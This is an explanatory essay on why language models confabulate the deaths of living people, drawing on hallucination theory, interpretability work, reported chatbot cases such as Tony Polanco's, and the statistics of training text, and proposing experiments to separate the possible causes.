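# Why language models confabulate the deaths of living people

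## What a false death claim is and how a chatbot answers a question about a person

According to PPC Land's *Google AI incorrectly declares journalist Dave Barry dead*, Google's AI Overview gave 20 November 2024 as the date the American humor columnist Dave Barry died, and Barry, who was alive, wrote to Google to object. A language model writes these summaries, which appear above Google's search results. Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and they also run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. When one of them declares a living person dead, it may add a cause of death, a place, and made-up obituaries.

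Vital status means whether a person is alive or dead at a given date. The date matters because "she is alive" can be true when someone writes it and false when a chatbot repeats it two years later. A false death claim is a statement that a living person has died, and a false life claim is a statement that a dead person is still alive. CBS News found a dozen false life claims in posts by Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, from the day after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

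Other Grok posts accepted that Kirk was dead but gave a false date for the assassination. These posts got his vital status right, so they should not be counted as false death claims. Some answers fit neither definition. For example, after officials had confirmed Kirk's death, Grok also wrote that reports of it "remain conflicting," which left his vital status open.

### From training text to an answer

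When a user asks a chatbot "Who is X?", the answer depends first on pretraining, the long opening stage of training. Developers gather a very large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An automatic procedure compares those probabilities with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. After enough repetitions, the model gives high probability to text that resembles what people write.

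To answer a question, the model uses the same calculation to compute probabilities for the first token of the reply. The software picks a token, and the model then computes probabilities for the next one from the question and the reply so far. The weights hold a great deal of information about people, but not as a register with a separate entry and date of death for each person. If a reply begins "She was a novelist who", then "died in" may be a likely continuation whether or not this novelist has died.

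It is tempting to blame bad training text for the errors that follow. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that pretraining would produce errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. Their argument compares two tasks: writing valid statements, and sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any model that writes can also sort, if one counts as "valid" every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Its mistakes at sorting then set a floor under its mistakes at writing:

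error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, which the researchers argue is small after pretraining. Birthdays illustrate the bound. If a person's birthday wasn't in the training data, a model can hardly tell the right date from a wrong one, because nothing else in a text reveals it. There are also 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* contrasts this with spelling, which follows patterns, to explain why large models seldom misspell words yet get specific facts wrong.

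A date of death is the same kind of fact as a birthday, with far more wrong options, but the question of whether someone is alive has only one false answer for each true one. For that question, |V|/|E| equals 1 and this simple form of the bound drops to zero or below. Kalai and colleagues cover true-or-false questions with separate theorems. The birthday argument therefore explains fairly well why a model that has begun to name a date of death names a wrong one, but it explains much less about why the reply mentioned a death at all.

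In their proof, Kalai and colleagues trace the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language, whether or not the model predicts one word at a time. They extend the analysis to systems that search the web.

### Training to be helpful, and to abstain

After pretraining, a model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. In a second stage, called post-training, developers use example conversations and ratings of answers to train it to respond helpfully. They also try to teach it abstention, which means answering "I don't know" instead of guessing.

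Most of the standard tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues argue that models tuned to do well on such tests always behave as if they were taking an exam. On 11 May 2025 they asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

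Post-training does have an effect, though. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes part of the mechanism, a circuit in the model Claude 3.5 Haiku that is on by default and leads it to decline a question for lack of information. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features that suppress the circuit, and the model answers. An unfamiliar name, "Michael Batkin", leaves the circuit on. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model replied quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

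The same failure occurs without any tampering when the model recognises a name but has almost no other information about the person. The suppression still happens, and the model invents a plausible answer. The tampering experiments are good evidence about the mechanism because the researchers changed the cause and observed the effect. However, they covered only one model, and Anthropic cautions that the method captures only a fraction of the computation. The published examples concern sports and similar facts, so extending them to deaths is an inference, though a natural one.

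### Memory and retrieval

A chatbot can answer from what it learned in training or from pages it has just fetched, and the source matters a lot when the question is whether someone is alive.

A model answering from memory relies only on its weights, which reflect text up to the training cutoff, the date after which the training text contains little or nothing. Deaths after the cutoff are missing, and so are later corrections of false reports. Models can also get older facts wrong. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three systems for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none searched the web. ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout each gave a different wrong title, with the years 2002, 2005 and 2007. The correct year was 2001.

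With retrieval, the system first runs a search or looks up a record, then adds the text it finds to the user's question, and the model predicts a reply from both. A news story from this morning can therefore outweigh training text from two years ago. But the reply is still a prediction, and the model can attach a true sentence to the wrong person or add something no page contains. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reported on an analysis in which about one in nine claims in AI Overviews lacked support in the pages they cited. Links under an answer are therefore weak assurance that the pages support it. The figure does not estimate how often AI Overviews wrongly declare someone dead, because it is not specific to claims about deaths and an unsupported claim may still be true.

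CBS News, for example, reported that the day after Kirk was killed, a Google AI Overview identified a man who had only asked Kirk a question as the person the FBI was looking for. A Google spokesperson said its systems may have "misinterpreted web content or missed some context".

### Why "confabulation"

Most research papers call a fluent false statement from a language model a hallucination. The word suggests a false perception, but a model answering from memory perceives nothing. Kalai and colleagues themselves note that the error "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience". Confabulation is a closer term, which neurologists use when a patient with a damaged memory fills a gap with a plausible account without intending to deceive anyone. Anthropic uses the verb "confabulate" for what Claude does after its default refusal has wrongly switched off.

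The term "confabulation" fits less well when a system accurately repeats a false web page, because someone else made up the claim. The answer is still a false death claim, which is one reason to define such claims by their content and treat their origin as a separate question.

### Five causes and their signs

Five causes can produce a false death claim, and each tends to leave different evidence in the transcript of the conversation.

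| Cause | How it leads to the error | Sign in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Obituary-style training text | Many short life stories end with a death, so this type of text makes a death likely before any fact about the person counts (the genre prior) | Past tense throughout; a list of achievements, then a death and a "legacy"; no source |
| Thin knowledge of less famous people | The model recognises the name, holds few facts and fills the gaps | The date, place or cause of death changes when the user asks again in a new conversation |
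| Training cutoff | The text about the person stops at some date | Ages, jobs and events all stop at about the same time; an old illness or rumor appears without the later recovery or denial. A false life claim is the more usual result |
| A presupposition, meaning something the question takes for granted | "When did she die?" assumes a death, and the model supplies a date to match | The death appears after "When did she die?" and vanishes after "Is she alive?" |
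| Retrieval that goes wrong | The system merges two people who share a name (same-name confusion) or trusts a false page | The date belongs to a namesake, or matches a false report on a page the answer cites |

In *AI & I*, Dameron quotes a passage about himself that is written almost purely in the obituary style. It lists the magazines he wrote for and then continues, "Unfortunately, Emerson passed away in 2020, leaving behind a legacy". The three birthdays from DeepSeek-V3 are the clearest small example of an answer that changes when the question is repeated. Same-name confusion is harder to spot because each detail may be true. In *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, Forrester (2026) calls this entity conflation, where true facts about different people combine into one false answer.

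These signs are inferences from how each cause works, and they are more useful for suspecting a cause than for confirming it. A model that gives the same date in ten attempts may only be assigning a high probability to one wrong date. Causes can also combine, and a leading question about an obscure person with a famous dead namesake could involve three of them.

### Premature obituaries before chatbots

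False reports of living people's deaths long predate chatbots. News organizations write obituaries of famous people in advance and sometimes publish one by mistake, as Bloomberg did in 2008 with Steve Jobs, who lived until 2011.

Hoaxes are more common. Guzmán (2026) describes several in *Billy Joel is not dead, publicist confirms following Google death hoax*. Wikipedia reported in 2007 that the comedian Sinbad had died of a heart attack, a fake social media post may have started the 2012 rumor that Cher had died, and a Facebook page announced Jackie Chan's death in 2013. Chan responded with a photograph of himself showing that day's date.

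Automated systems now pass such hoaxes on. In August 2026 a Google search card gave a date of death for Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. McNeal (2026), in *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead*, traced the date to a vandalised Wikipedia page, which Google's systems had apparently copied. Five weeks later an information box in Google's results showed "Died Sept. 17, 2026" for the singer Billy Joel, whose publicist had just been emailing with him. Neither report describes a chatbot's answer. Copying a false date into a box is an older and simpler failure than confabulation, and lists of "AI death errors" that mix the two overstate what language models did. However, a chatbot that searches the web can find the same false pages, and people now use language models to help write them. Smith (2025), in *AI is fueling a surge in celebrity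 death hoaxes*, reported that AI-generated fake obituaries were flooding social platforms.

Clerical mistakes are the best documented of the human errors because the United States government counts them. The Social Security Administration, which pays federal pensions, keeps a Death Master File that other agencies and outside organizations use to match records. According to the newest figures, in the SSA Office of Inspector General's *Audit Finds Social Security Administration's Employees Did Not Always Document Reasons* (2026), the agency posted about 5.6 million death records in 2025 and later found 12,504 of them, or 0.22 percent, to be wrong.

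Earlier official figures were somewhat lower. At a 2015 Senate hearing, the inspector general spoke of fewer than 1,000 cases a month and another official of "fewer than 9,000 a year", according to TheBlaze's *Dead or alive thousands of people stump Social Security every year* (2015). The Social Security Administration's *Social Security Provides Update about its Death Record* (2025) put the error rate at less than one-third of 1 percent of more than three million death reports a year, or roughly 10,000 people. The 12,504 errors of 2025 would be about 0.4 percent of three million reports, but a precise rate depends on the denominator, and the other recent total, 5.6 million records, measures something different. A fair reading is that around ten thousand living Americans a year are wrongly recorded as dead, with somewhat more in 2025.

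Some false death records begin when a technician types the wrong Social Security number and records one person's death under another person's name, much as a search system confuses namesakes. Others begin when a relative, a bank or another agency sends the Social Security Administration a false report and it believes the report. The consequences can be severe, because benefits stop until the person proves they are alive. The agency can correct its record and issue a letter confirming the correction, but a false death claim that a model generates from its weights has no such entry for a clerk to delete.

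### The state of the evidence

There is no equivalent of the Death Master File audit for chatbots. The evidence consists mostly of reported cases: columns and complaints by people whom chatbots had described as dead, news stories, and entries in catalogues such as the AI Incident Database, whose *Incident 1205* collects reports that Grok and Perplexity, an AI search engine, stated that Kirk was alive. Such cases can show that an error happened, but not how often errors happen. The dozen Grok posts that CBS News found could be out of fifty or fifty thousand.

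Reported cases are also a skewed sample, because they come from people who look themselves up, and disproportionately from columnists, who can write about what they find. If a chatbot tells someone that their retired teacher has died, the teacher may never hear of it. The evidence also disappears. For example, the AI Overview that named the wrong man after the Kirk shooting had stopped doing so by the next morning.

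Few researchers have measured false death claims directly, so much of any explanation has to extrapolate from measurements on related questions, such as birthdays, dissertation titles and unsupported claims in search summaries. Many of the well-known cases also date from 2023, so their transcripts are evidence about systems that their makers have since replaced, perhaps several times.

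## How obituaries in the training text shape biographies

In 2023 the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman asked some friends to have ChatGPT write their biographies, and some got back glowing accounts that ended with their untimely deaths. In his Prospect column, Zuckerman called this "an explainable bias", since "many biographies appear in the form of obituaries." He attributed the deaths to the genre prior, the expectation of a death that comes with this type of text.

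Zuckerman made the remark in a bracketed aside. He didn't say how many friends ChatGPT wrongly described as dead or which version they used, and he didn't test the explanation. The explanation is worth taking seriously mainly because the other errors he found seem to have the same origin.

### The pull towards a typical life

When Zuckerman repeatedly asked ChatGPT for his own biography, it kept making certain mistakes. It gave him a master's degree, usually from Harvard, or sometimes a doctorate from MIT. He has taught at both universities but holds only a bachelor's degree. It also gave some of his friends a MacArthur "genius grant" and several computer scientists Nobel prizes, although there is no Nobel prize in computer science. Nearly every biography included a spouse and two children, even when the subject was single.

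Zuckerman's explanation is that people with biographies online tend to have prestigious degrees and awards, and that those who mention their families are mostly happy with them. A pull towards the typical biography would account for all of ChatGPT's errors, whereas a tendency to flatter users would account for the prizes but not the two children, and still less a death. This favours Zuckerman's explanation, though the evidence is one columnist's informal experiment with a circle of friends.

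In *Why ChatGPT lies about me*, the business author Josh Bernoff found 14 false statements in a 142-word answer to "Who is Josh Bernoff?" They included an MBA from Harvard Business School and a classics degree from Harvard College, though his actual degree is in mathematics, from Penn State. Bernoff traced most of the errors to phrases that often occur together in the biographies of business speakers. But he also noted that Charlene Li, his coauthor on the book *Groundswell*, does have an MBA from Harvard Business School and a first degree from Harvard. His false degrees may therefore have come from text about her, a real person close to him in the training text. An invented death may likewise have a specific source, even when it looks like a typical detail.

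*Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024) examines how little variety models produce when asked for something random. One of its tests compared random biographies of fictional notable people, and the same birth date, birthplace and professions recurred among only five from Meta's Llama-2 model. Because the people were fictional, the repetition must have come from the model's own defaults or from the prompt, which included one worked example, a neuroscientist from Cambridge, Massachusetts. The result supports the idea that models fall back on stock biographical details, but it doesn't show whether they invent deaths in the same way, because the prompt asked for a date of birth and not a date of death.

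### Tony Polanco's transcript

One of the fullest transcripts of a false death claim concerns Tony Polanco, a writer at the technology site Tom's Guide. In February 2023, a colleague who was using ChatGPT to look up prominent gaming and technology journalists asked it who Polanco was. Polanco went through the answer line by line in *WTF?! ChatGPT says that I'm dead*.

ChatGPT's first sentence describes Polanco as "a video game journalist and content creator who passed away on April 2021." The phrase may have come from sentences that gave a full date, since "on" calls for a day as well as a month. The career facts that follow are mostly right. Polanco wrote for the gaming site The Koalition, but for little more than a year, not as the "long-time writer and editor" ChatGPT described. He also hosted the podcast ChatGPT named, but ChatGPT put that in the past tense too, when he was still recording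 it twice a week.

After describing Polanco's career, ChatGPT called him "a beloved figure among his peers and fans", wrote that "his passing was a great loss to the gaming industry", and said he would be remembered for his passion, enthusiasm and dedication. If "gaming" were changed to "public relations" or "journalism", these sentences would fit thousands of other people, as one would expect if they came from the conventions of obituaries rather than from facts about Polanco.

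Polanco's editor then asked again, "Who is Tony Polanco?", and ChatGPT again said he was dead. When asked how he had died, it replied that the cause was never disclosed and that he had died on 13 September 2021, aged 38. Polanco was 41 on that date, so the age doesn't match his real date of birth either.

None of the reported questions before ChatGPT's first death claim assumed that the person had died, and "Who is" even suggests a living person. The request for a cause of death did assume a death, but ChatGPT had already claimed one.

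When told that Polanco was alive, ChatGPT apologised but stated that its information ended in September 2021 and that reports of his death had been circulating at the time. Polanco knew of no such reports and thought his phone would have "gone haywire" if there had been any. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which could search the web, described him as alive in wording nearly copied from his profiles on Twitter and the journalism site Muck Rack. Present-tense text about him was therefore easy to find.

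### Why a changing date points to invention

If a false report of Polanco's death had been in the training text, copies of it would usually have repeated the same date, and a model that had learned the report would give that date most of the time. A model that has learned only that biographies like this one tend to include a death assigns similar probabilities to many recent dates, so it can give a different one in each new conversation.

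A rough calculation with made-up numbers shows how strongly a single disagreement suggests that the model invented the date. If a remembered report put 90 percent of the probability on one date, two independent answers would disagree about 19 percent of the time. If the model instead spread its probability evenly over 24 months, two answers would name different months about 96 percent of the time. A disagreement is then about five times as likely if the model is inventing a date as if it is remembering one. This is decent evidence but not proof, because a model can also remember a report faintly or have seen two conflicting ones. The second date also makes memory less likely, because it falls in the month that ChatGPT gave as its cutoff, which would have left a real report under three weeks to get into the training text.

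The same thing happened to Gerard Corbett, a public relations executive who commented under Bernoff's article. ChatGPT wrote that Corbett "passed away in January 2021, leaving behind a legacy as a leader" in his profession. When he objected, it changed its answer to say that he was alive as of its cutoff. He later entered his name again, and the answer began "Gerard F Corbett (1947-2014)". The same stock phrase appeared in a biography of Dameron, which said that he had passed away "leaving behind a legacy", although he wrote for magazines and had no connection to Corbett's field.

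For both Polanco and Corbett, a new answer repeated the death but changed the date. This would be expected if the death came from the conventions of the genre and the date had no source. Kalai and colleagues similarly got three different birthdays from DeepSeek-V3, but in that case a correct date existed, whereas Polanco and Corbett had no date of death.

Repetition does not show that an answer is true, because models can also repeat a wrong one. Zuckerman's false Harvard degree appeared repeatedly, and Llama-2 reused birth dates for people who never existed.

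### Deaths leave text behind and survival does not

The hypothesis must explain why so much text about people concerns their deaths. Part of the reason is that people write about what is notable. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme gave the name "reporting bias" to the gap between how often things happen and how often text mentions them. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" occurred nearly four times as often as "breathed". "Won the race" occurred more than six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners. Gordon and Van Durme attribute this to writers leaving out what readers can take for granted and including what readers will find interesting.

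People assume that a working journalist such as Tony Polanco is alive, so no one reports it. When someone dies, relatives place a notice, colleagues write tributes, and Wikipedia's editors change "is" to "was" in the first sentence of the person's article, often very quickly. Readers also seek out this material. TechSpot reported that "Deaths in 2025" was Wikipedia's second most-read article of that year, with 42.5 million views.

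Writers mostly state that someone is alive when this is surprising, for example when the person is a hundred years old or has just been the target of a death hoax. Wikipedia is a partial exception because it sorts biographies into a category called "Living people". However, that label is separate from the prose, and developers may remove it when they clean web pages for training.

Any sentence of the form "she teaches at Leeds" implies that she was alive when someone wrote it. A model that has learned from hundreds of such sentences about a person has good grounds for continuing in the present tense, but the grounds are much weaker if there were only two or three. A careful human reader could then still infer that the person is alive, because a death would have left an obituary and there isn't one. But a missing obituary is not text that a model can learn to copy through next-token training,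 so the model would have to make this inference itself.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much reporting bias models pick up from text. Shwartz and Choi (2020) found that the models of the time partly corrected for it, giving better estimates for common things that people rarely mention, but overestimated very rare events even more than their training text did. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) offers a related explanation for why models misjudge how likely some events are. Impossible events are almost absent from text, so models correctly rate them as unlikely, while unlikely but newsworthy events appear so often that models may rate them as highly as everyday ones. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, for the typical colours of objects and concluded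 that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias.

None of these studies tested claims about deaths, and the optimistic result about colours probably does not extend to them. A model can work out a typical colour by generalising from many mentions, because the colour is shared by a whole class. Whether a particular journalist is alive is a fact about one person, and generalising from other journalists' biographies would produce the false report of a death.

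### A mixture with invented numbers

A simple formula illustrates how a genre could cause false death claims even when nothing in the training text reports the death. Language models do not calculate this sum as a separate step, and the numbers below are invented.

P(death sentence) = w × P(death | what is known of the person) + (1 − w) × P(death | genre)

The left side is the probability that a generated biography of a living person will include a death. The weight w, between 0 and 1, measures how much the answer depends on facts about the person rather than on the type of text. Suppose the known facts clearly indicate that the person is alive, so the first probability is only 0.001, and 30 percent of biographies of this type report a death, so the second is 0.3.

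| Weight w | Share from the person's facts | Share from the genre | Chance of a death sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00099 | 0.003 | about 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0.03 | about 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.15 | about 15% |
| 0.2 | 0.0002 | 0.24 | about 24% |

Even at w = 0.9, the genre contributes about 97 percent of the risk, so the risk would barely change if the facts about the person implied a zero chance of death instead of 0.001. The risk falls if w rises or if the genre contains fewer deaths. The value of w probably depends mostly on how much the model has learned about the person. With w = 0.2 and a genre in which 5 percent of biographies report a death, the chance is about 4 percent instead of 24 percent.

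Experiments partly support this picture. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on biographies of made-up people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. The models first learned how common each value was across the population. At that stage they predicted as well as possible without knowing anything about any individual, which corresponds to w = 0. Their performance then stayed flat for a time that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, before they learned who had which attribute.

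The researchers also examined the models' attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token affects the next prediction. In the first stage, the person's name received relatively little attention, probably because the models were predicting from the type of attribute alone. This gives some support to the mixture explanation, because it shows that a model can produce text about a named person from general patterns before the name has much effect on its predictions.

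Other results from the same experiments do not fit the formula. When Zucchet and colleagues tested the models on people who had not appeared in training, the models predicted particular wrong values with too much confidence instead of falling back on the population's overall pattern. They were less confident than they were about familiar people, and the overconfidence began at the same time as they learned true facts about others. A real chatbot could be more erratic than the mixture suggests, declaring one obscure person dead almost every time and another almost never. The made-up biographies contained no deaths, so applying the findings to whether someone is alive is an inference.

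### Where in the biography the death falls

The false deaths of Zuckerman's friends and Dameron appeared at the end of their biographies, in Dameron's case in the last sentence of a short paragraph. In *Does ChatGPT Think You're Dead?* (2023), Steve Dunlop, a former television reporter, describes asking ChatGPT for a three-paragraph essay about his career. The essay credited him with covering the "Son of Sam" murders of the 1970s, which he never did, and left out the big stories he did cover, including the trial of Robert Chambers and the sentencing of Mafia leaders. Its closing lines said that people still celebrated his work and that "he passed away in 1999."

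A model may produce such endings because it runs out of facts about the person and starts generating false ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea, which they call facts exhaustion, on OpenAI's GPT-4o in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They asked for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words, broke each answer into single facts, and checked those against Wikipedia and then Google Search. These sources supported about 94.5 percent of the facts in the 100-word biographies, 92.2 percent at 200 words and 90.5 percent at around 500.

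Zhao and colleagues then compared three explanations for the decline. To test whether early errors cause later ones, they made a correct first sentence false, for instance by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and let the model continue. The accuracy of the second sentence fell by only half a percentage point, and the rest of the biography was no worse. The amount of preceding text also made little difference. A 200-word section on a person's career was about 92.5 percent accurate after a short section on early life and 92.3 percent accurate after one of around 400 words. The amount the model had to write about a single topic did matter. When the same number of words covered two topics instead of one, accuracy rose by between 2.25 and 2.86 points, which supports the third explanation, facts exhaustion.

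Running out of facts explains why longer biographies contain more inventions, but not why a death should come last. In GPT-4o's biographies, 97.1 percent of the facts in the first sentence were supported, 92.0 percent in the second, and 90.8 percent across all sentences after the first. Most of the drop came right after the first sentence, with little sign of a collapse at the end. A model that runs out of facts can invent one almost anywhere, so something else must make that fact a death and put it in the final lines. The likely cause is the order of a life story, since a biography that runs from birth through career naturally ends with death.

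Confabulated biographies do not always end with the death. ChatGPT put Polanco's death in the first sentence, where GPT-4o's biographies were most accurate, and Corbett's second answer opened with his supposed dates. These openings also follow conventions, since newspaper obituaries usually report the death at once and encyclopedias put the years of birth and death after the name. Zuckerman's explanation may therefore be slightly too narrow, because biographies that end with a death resemble chronological life stories about dead people at least as much as they resemble newspaper obituaries.

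The experiment with false first sentences is also limited in what it can show about deaths, because an error about a death may spread through a biography in a way that an error about a birthday does not. After a wrong birthday, the rest of the biography can still be accurate. Once a reply states that someone has died, however, the past tense and tributes become much more likely, and Polanco's eulogy reads like a consequence of that first sentence.

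Where false deaths appear in biographies can be measured directly. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) examines lists of 25 facts generated by several families of models and labels each fact as correct, invented or repeated. Applying the same method to biographies of obscure living people would show whether a false death tends to appear where the correct facts run out or where a biography would conventionally mention a death.

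### How much biographical text concerns the dead

The formula's second probability depends on the share of biographical training text that reports its subject's death, and no published count seems to give that share. *Organize the Web* (2025), which sorts training web pages by topic and format, comes close. But it places obituaries under "Nonfiction Writing", together with profiles, editorials, essays and memoirs, so it gives no separate figure for them. Personal "About" pages, which are nearly always about living people, have their own category.

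Researchers could, without much difficulty, estimate at least roughly what share of a training collection is obituaries by running a topic classifier over it. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes how researchers used a language model to assign a topic to each of the recent articles they had collected from American newspapers' feeds over three months. They added a category for obituaries because the standard list of news topics has no top-level one.

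Some biographical collections include only dead people. A large Australian biographical dictionary published in 1949 admitted only people who had died before the end of 1942, and Poland's main national dictionary covers about 25,000 people, all of whom died by the end of 2000. Staff pages, speaker introductions and book jackets, by contrast, almost always describe living people. The figure of 0.3 used above is plausible for a mixture of these texts, but so is 0.1 or 0.5. Counting documents wouldn't settle the figure, because it depends on which of these types of text the model draws on when given a prompt such as "Who is X?"

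### Two rival explanations and an experiment to separate them

A false death claim can also come from a namesake who died or from a false report in the training text, but neither explanation fits Polanco's case well. A dead namesake would have had one date of death and one age, and details of that person's career would probably have appeared in the answer, but nearly all the career details belonged to the right man. A false report would explain why each answer described him as dead, but would not easily explain two dates five months apart. ChatGPT's reference to "reports" is very weak evidence that any existed, because it came after an objection and was a plausible way to continue an apology. ChatGPT similarly told Zuckerman that it had been "further checking my records" about a friend's divorce, and it invented sources for the death of the privacy specialist Alexander Hanff.

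Dunlop's and Corbett's cases are harder to judge. ChatGPT gave only one date for Dunlop, and no one appears to have searched for namesakes of either man. Age may also have contributed. ChatGPT wrote that Dunlop had worked as a reporter from the 1970s and that Corbett was born in 1947, and people with such dates are more likely to have died than a man in his early forties. Dameron recalls asking ChatGPT "who I was and why I mattered", and if he typed those words in the past tense, the question itself may have suggested a death.

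The three explanations make different predictions, so an experiment could separate them.

| Explanation | Date over many repeated answers | Biographies of made-up people | Search of the training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genre prior | Varies widely | Deaths appear, more often in some types of biography | No report that the person died |
| Dead namesake | Settles on the namesake's date | Few or no deaths | An obituary of the namesake |
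| False report | Settles on the reported date | Few or no deaths | The report itself |

The experiment needs a model whose training text can be searched, such as OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI. Researchers could select living people whose names never occur near a report of a death, living people with a dead namesake, and made-up people with unique names. For each name, they would request fifty encyclopedia entries and fifty conference speaker introductions. Speaker introductions are almost always about living people, so if the genre causes the false deaths, they should be much rarer there, even though the model has the same information about the person. The made-up names would also provide a direct estimate of P(death | genre), which is now only a guess. A chatbot might refuse to describe unfamiliar people, so it would make sense to also test the version of the model from before post-training.

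Researchers could test causation by extending the synthetic biographies that Zucchet and colleagues used. They would add a date of death as a seventh attribute, mention it only for people who have died, and train otherwise identical models on populations in which 10, 30 or 50 percent are dead. If the models trained on more deaths also invented more deaths for living people, the obituary genre would be a cause of the error, not just something the false biographies resemble. The original models had only 44 million parameters, excluding those that represent individual tokens, so the experiment would take little compute by current standards.

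LLMpedia, which includes the article *Living people*, is an online encyclopedia that GPT-5-mini writes from memory, without retrieval. Its biographies of living people could be checked for false deaths, which would give an error rate for one recent model. Comparing that rate between subjects with and without a dead namesake would give a first indication of how many of the false deaths come from confusion over names.

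## Why less famous people are at greater risk

A language model learns about a person from the sentences that mention them, and most people appear in very few. Kandpal and colleagues studied the effect in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), as did Mallen and colleagues in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023). The "long tail" is the huge number of people, places and things that text rarely mentions. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) summarises this early work as showing that models are more accurate on facts supported by more training documents, and that sorting questions by the popularity of their subjects leads to similar conclusions.

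The pattern also holds for whole biographies. In *Anchored Decoding* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was substantially less accurate about people who rarely or very rarely appear in text than about those who appear often.

Popularity seems to matter much less for some other kinds of fact. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) reports a correlation of only −0.04 between how common a medical concept is and how often models invent a code for it. The concept counts come from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, and the models' training text may contain the concepts in quite different proportions. I would not infer much about people from this result, since a medical code is an arbitrary number and a biography is mostly prose.

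### Facts that a model has stored but fails to recall

The usual explanation for the long-tail effect was that models never learned the rare facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the fact appears and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two of them in reverse (for example, asking which band played a certain club instead of which club the band played). To count as recalling the fact, a model had to answer all four correctly more than half the time.

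They then compared facts from the least-read fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-read fifth. For Google's Gemini-3-Pro, the results were:

| | Least-read pages | Most-read pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the model had stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts it recalled directly | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts it recalled after "thinking" | about 83% | about 96% |

"Thinking" here means generating intermediate text before answering. It helped most with the rare facts, though a gap of 12.5 points remained. Smaller models also store fewer facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model failed to store 85 percent of the facts, and the largest failed to store 23 percent.

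If the same holds for facts about whether someone is alive, a model could describe a journalist as dead even though it has stored several sentences about her current job. The weight on personal facts in the mixture example would then depend on what the model retrieves for a particular question, so it could describe the same person as alive in one answer and dead in the next. Models that reason before answering should also make this mistake less often than the chatbots of 2023 did, though neither prediction has been tested.

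Calderon and colleagues also chose only facts that do not change with time, which excludes "she is alive." Even the least-read pages they used came from Wikipedia. For a similar test, Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, drew 10,000 subjects at random from Wikipedia, but dropped articles that were shorter than 2,000 characters or had fewer than ten statements in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database. Tests like these mostly leave out people such as a local reporter with a staff page and a few bylines.

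### The singleton rate

Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect errors about rarely mentioned people. Their link between generating and classifying implies that a model unable to tell a true birthday from a false one will also write false ones. How often the model can't tell them apart depends on how many birthdays its training text leaves out, which nobody can count directly. Kalai and colleagues estimate this number from singletons, which are prompts (such as a request for one person's birthday) that the training text answers exactly once. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples.

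The estimate goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose 1,000 birthday statements are drawn from an enormous supply, and 200 of them concern people who appear only once. The next statement then has about a 20 percent chance of concerning someone who has not appeared at all. A model that has to write that person's birthday has no basis for choosing among 365 dates, but if it imitates its training text, it will usually name one anyway. By this argument, the model's errors fall on people whose birthdays it never saw. The number of people who appear once only indicates how many such people there are, and the model may well have memorised the birthdays it saw once.

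The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99 percent, is:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ again measures poor calibration. If the singleton rate is 20 percent and a perfectly calibrated model is trained on 100 million examples, the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015, so the model must get at least 18 percent of birthdays wrong. With only a million examples, the third term grows to 0.118 and the minimum error rate drops to about 8 percent. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate of roughly the singleton rate, so for large amounts of text, the formula's minimum is close to the lowest error rate such a model can achieve.

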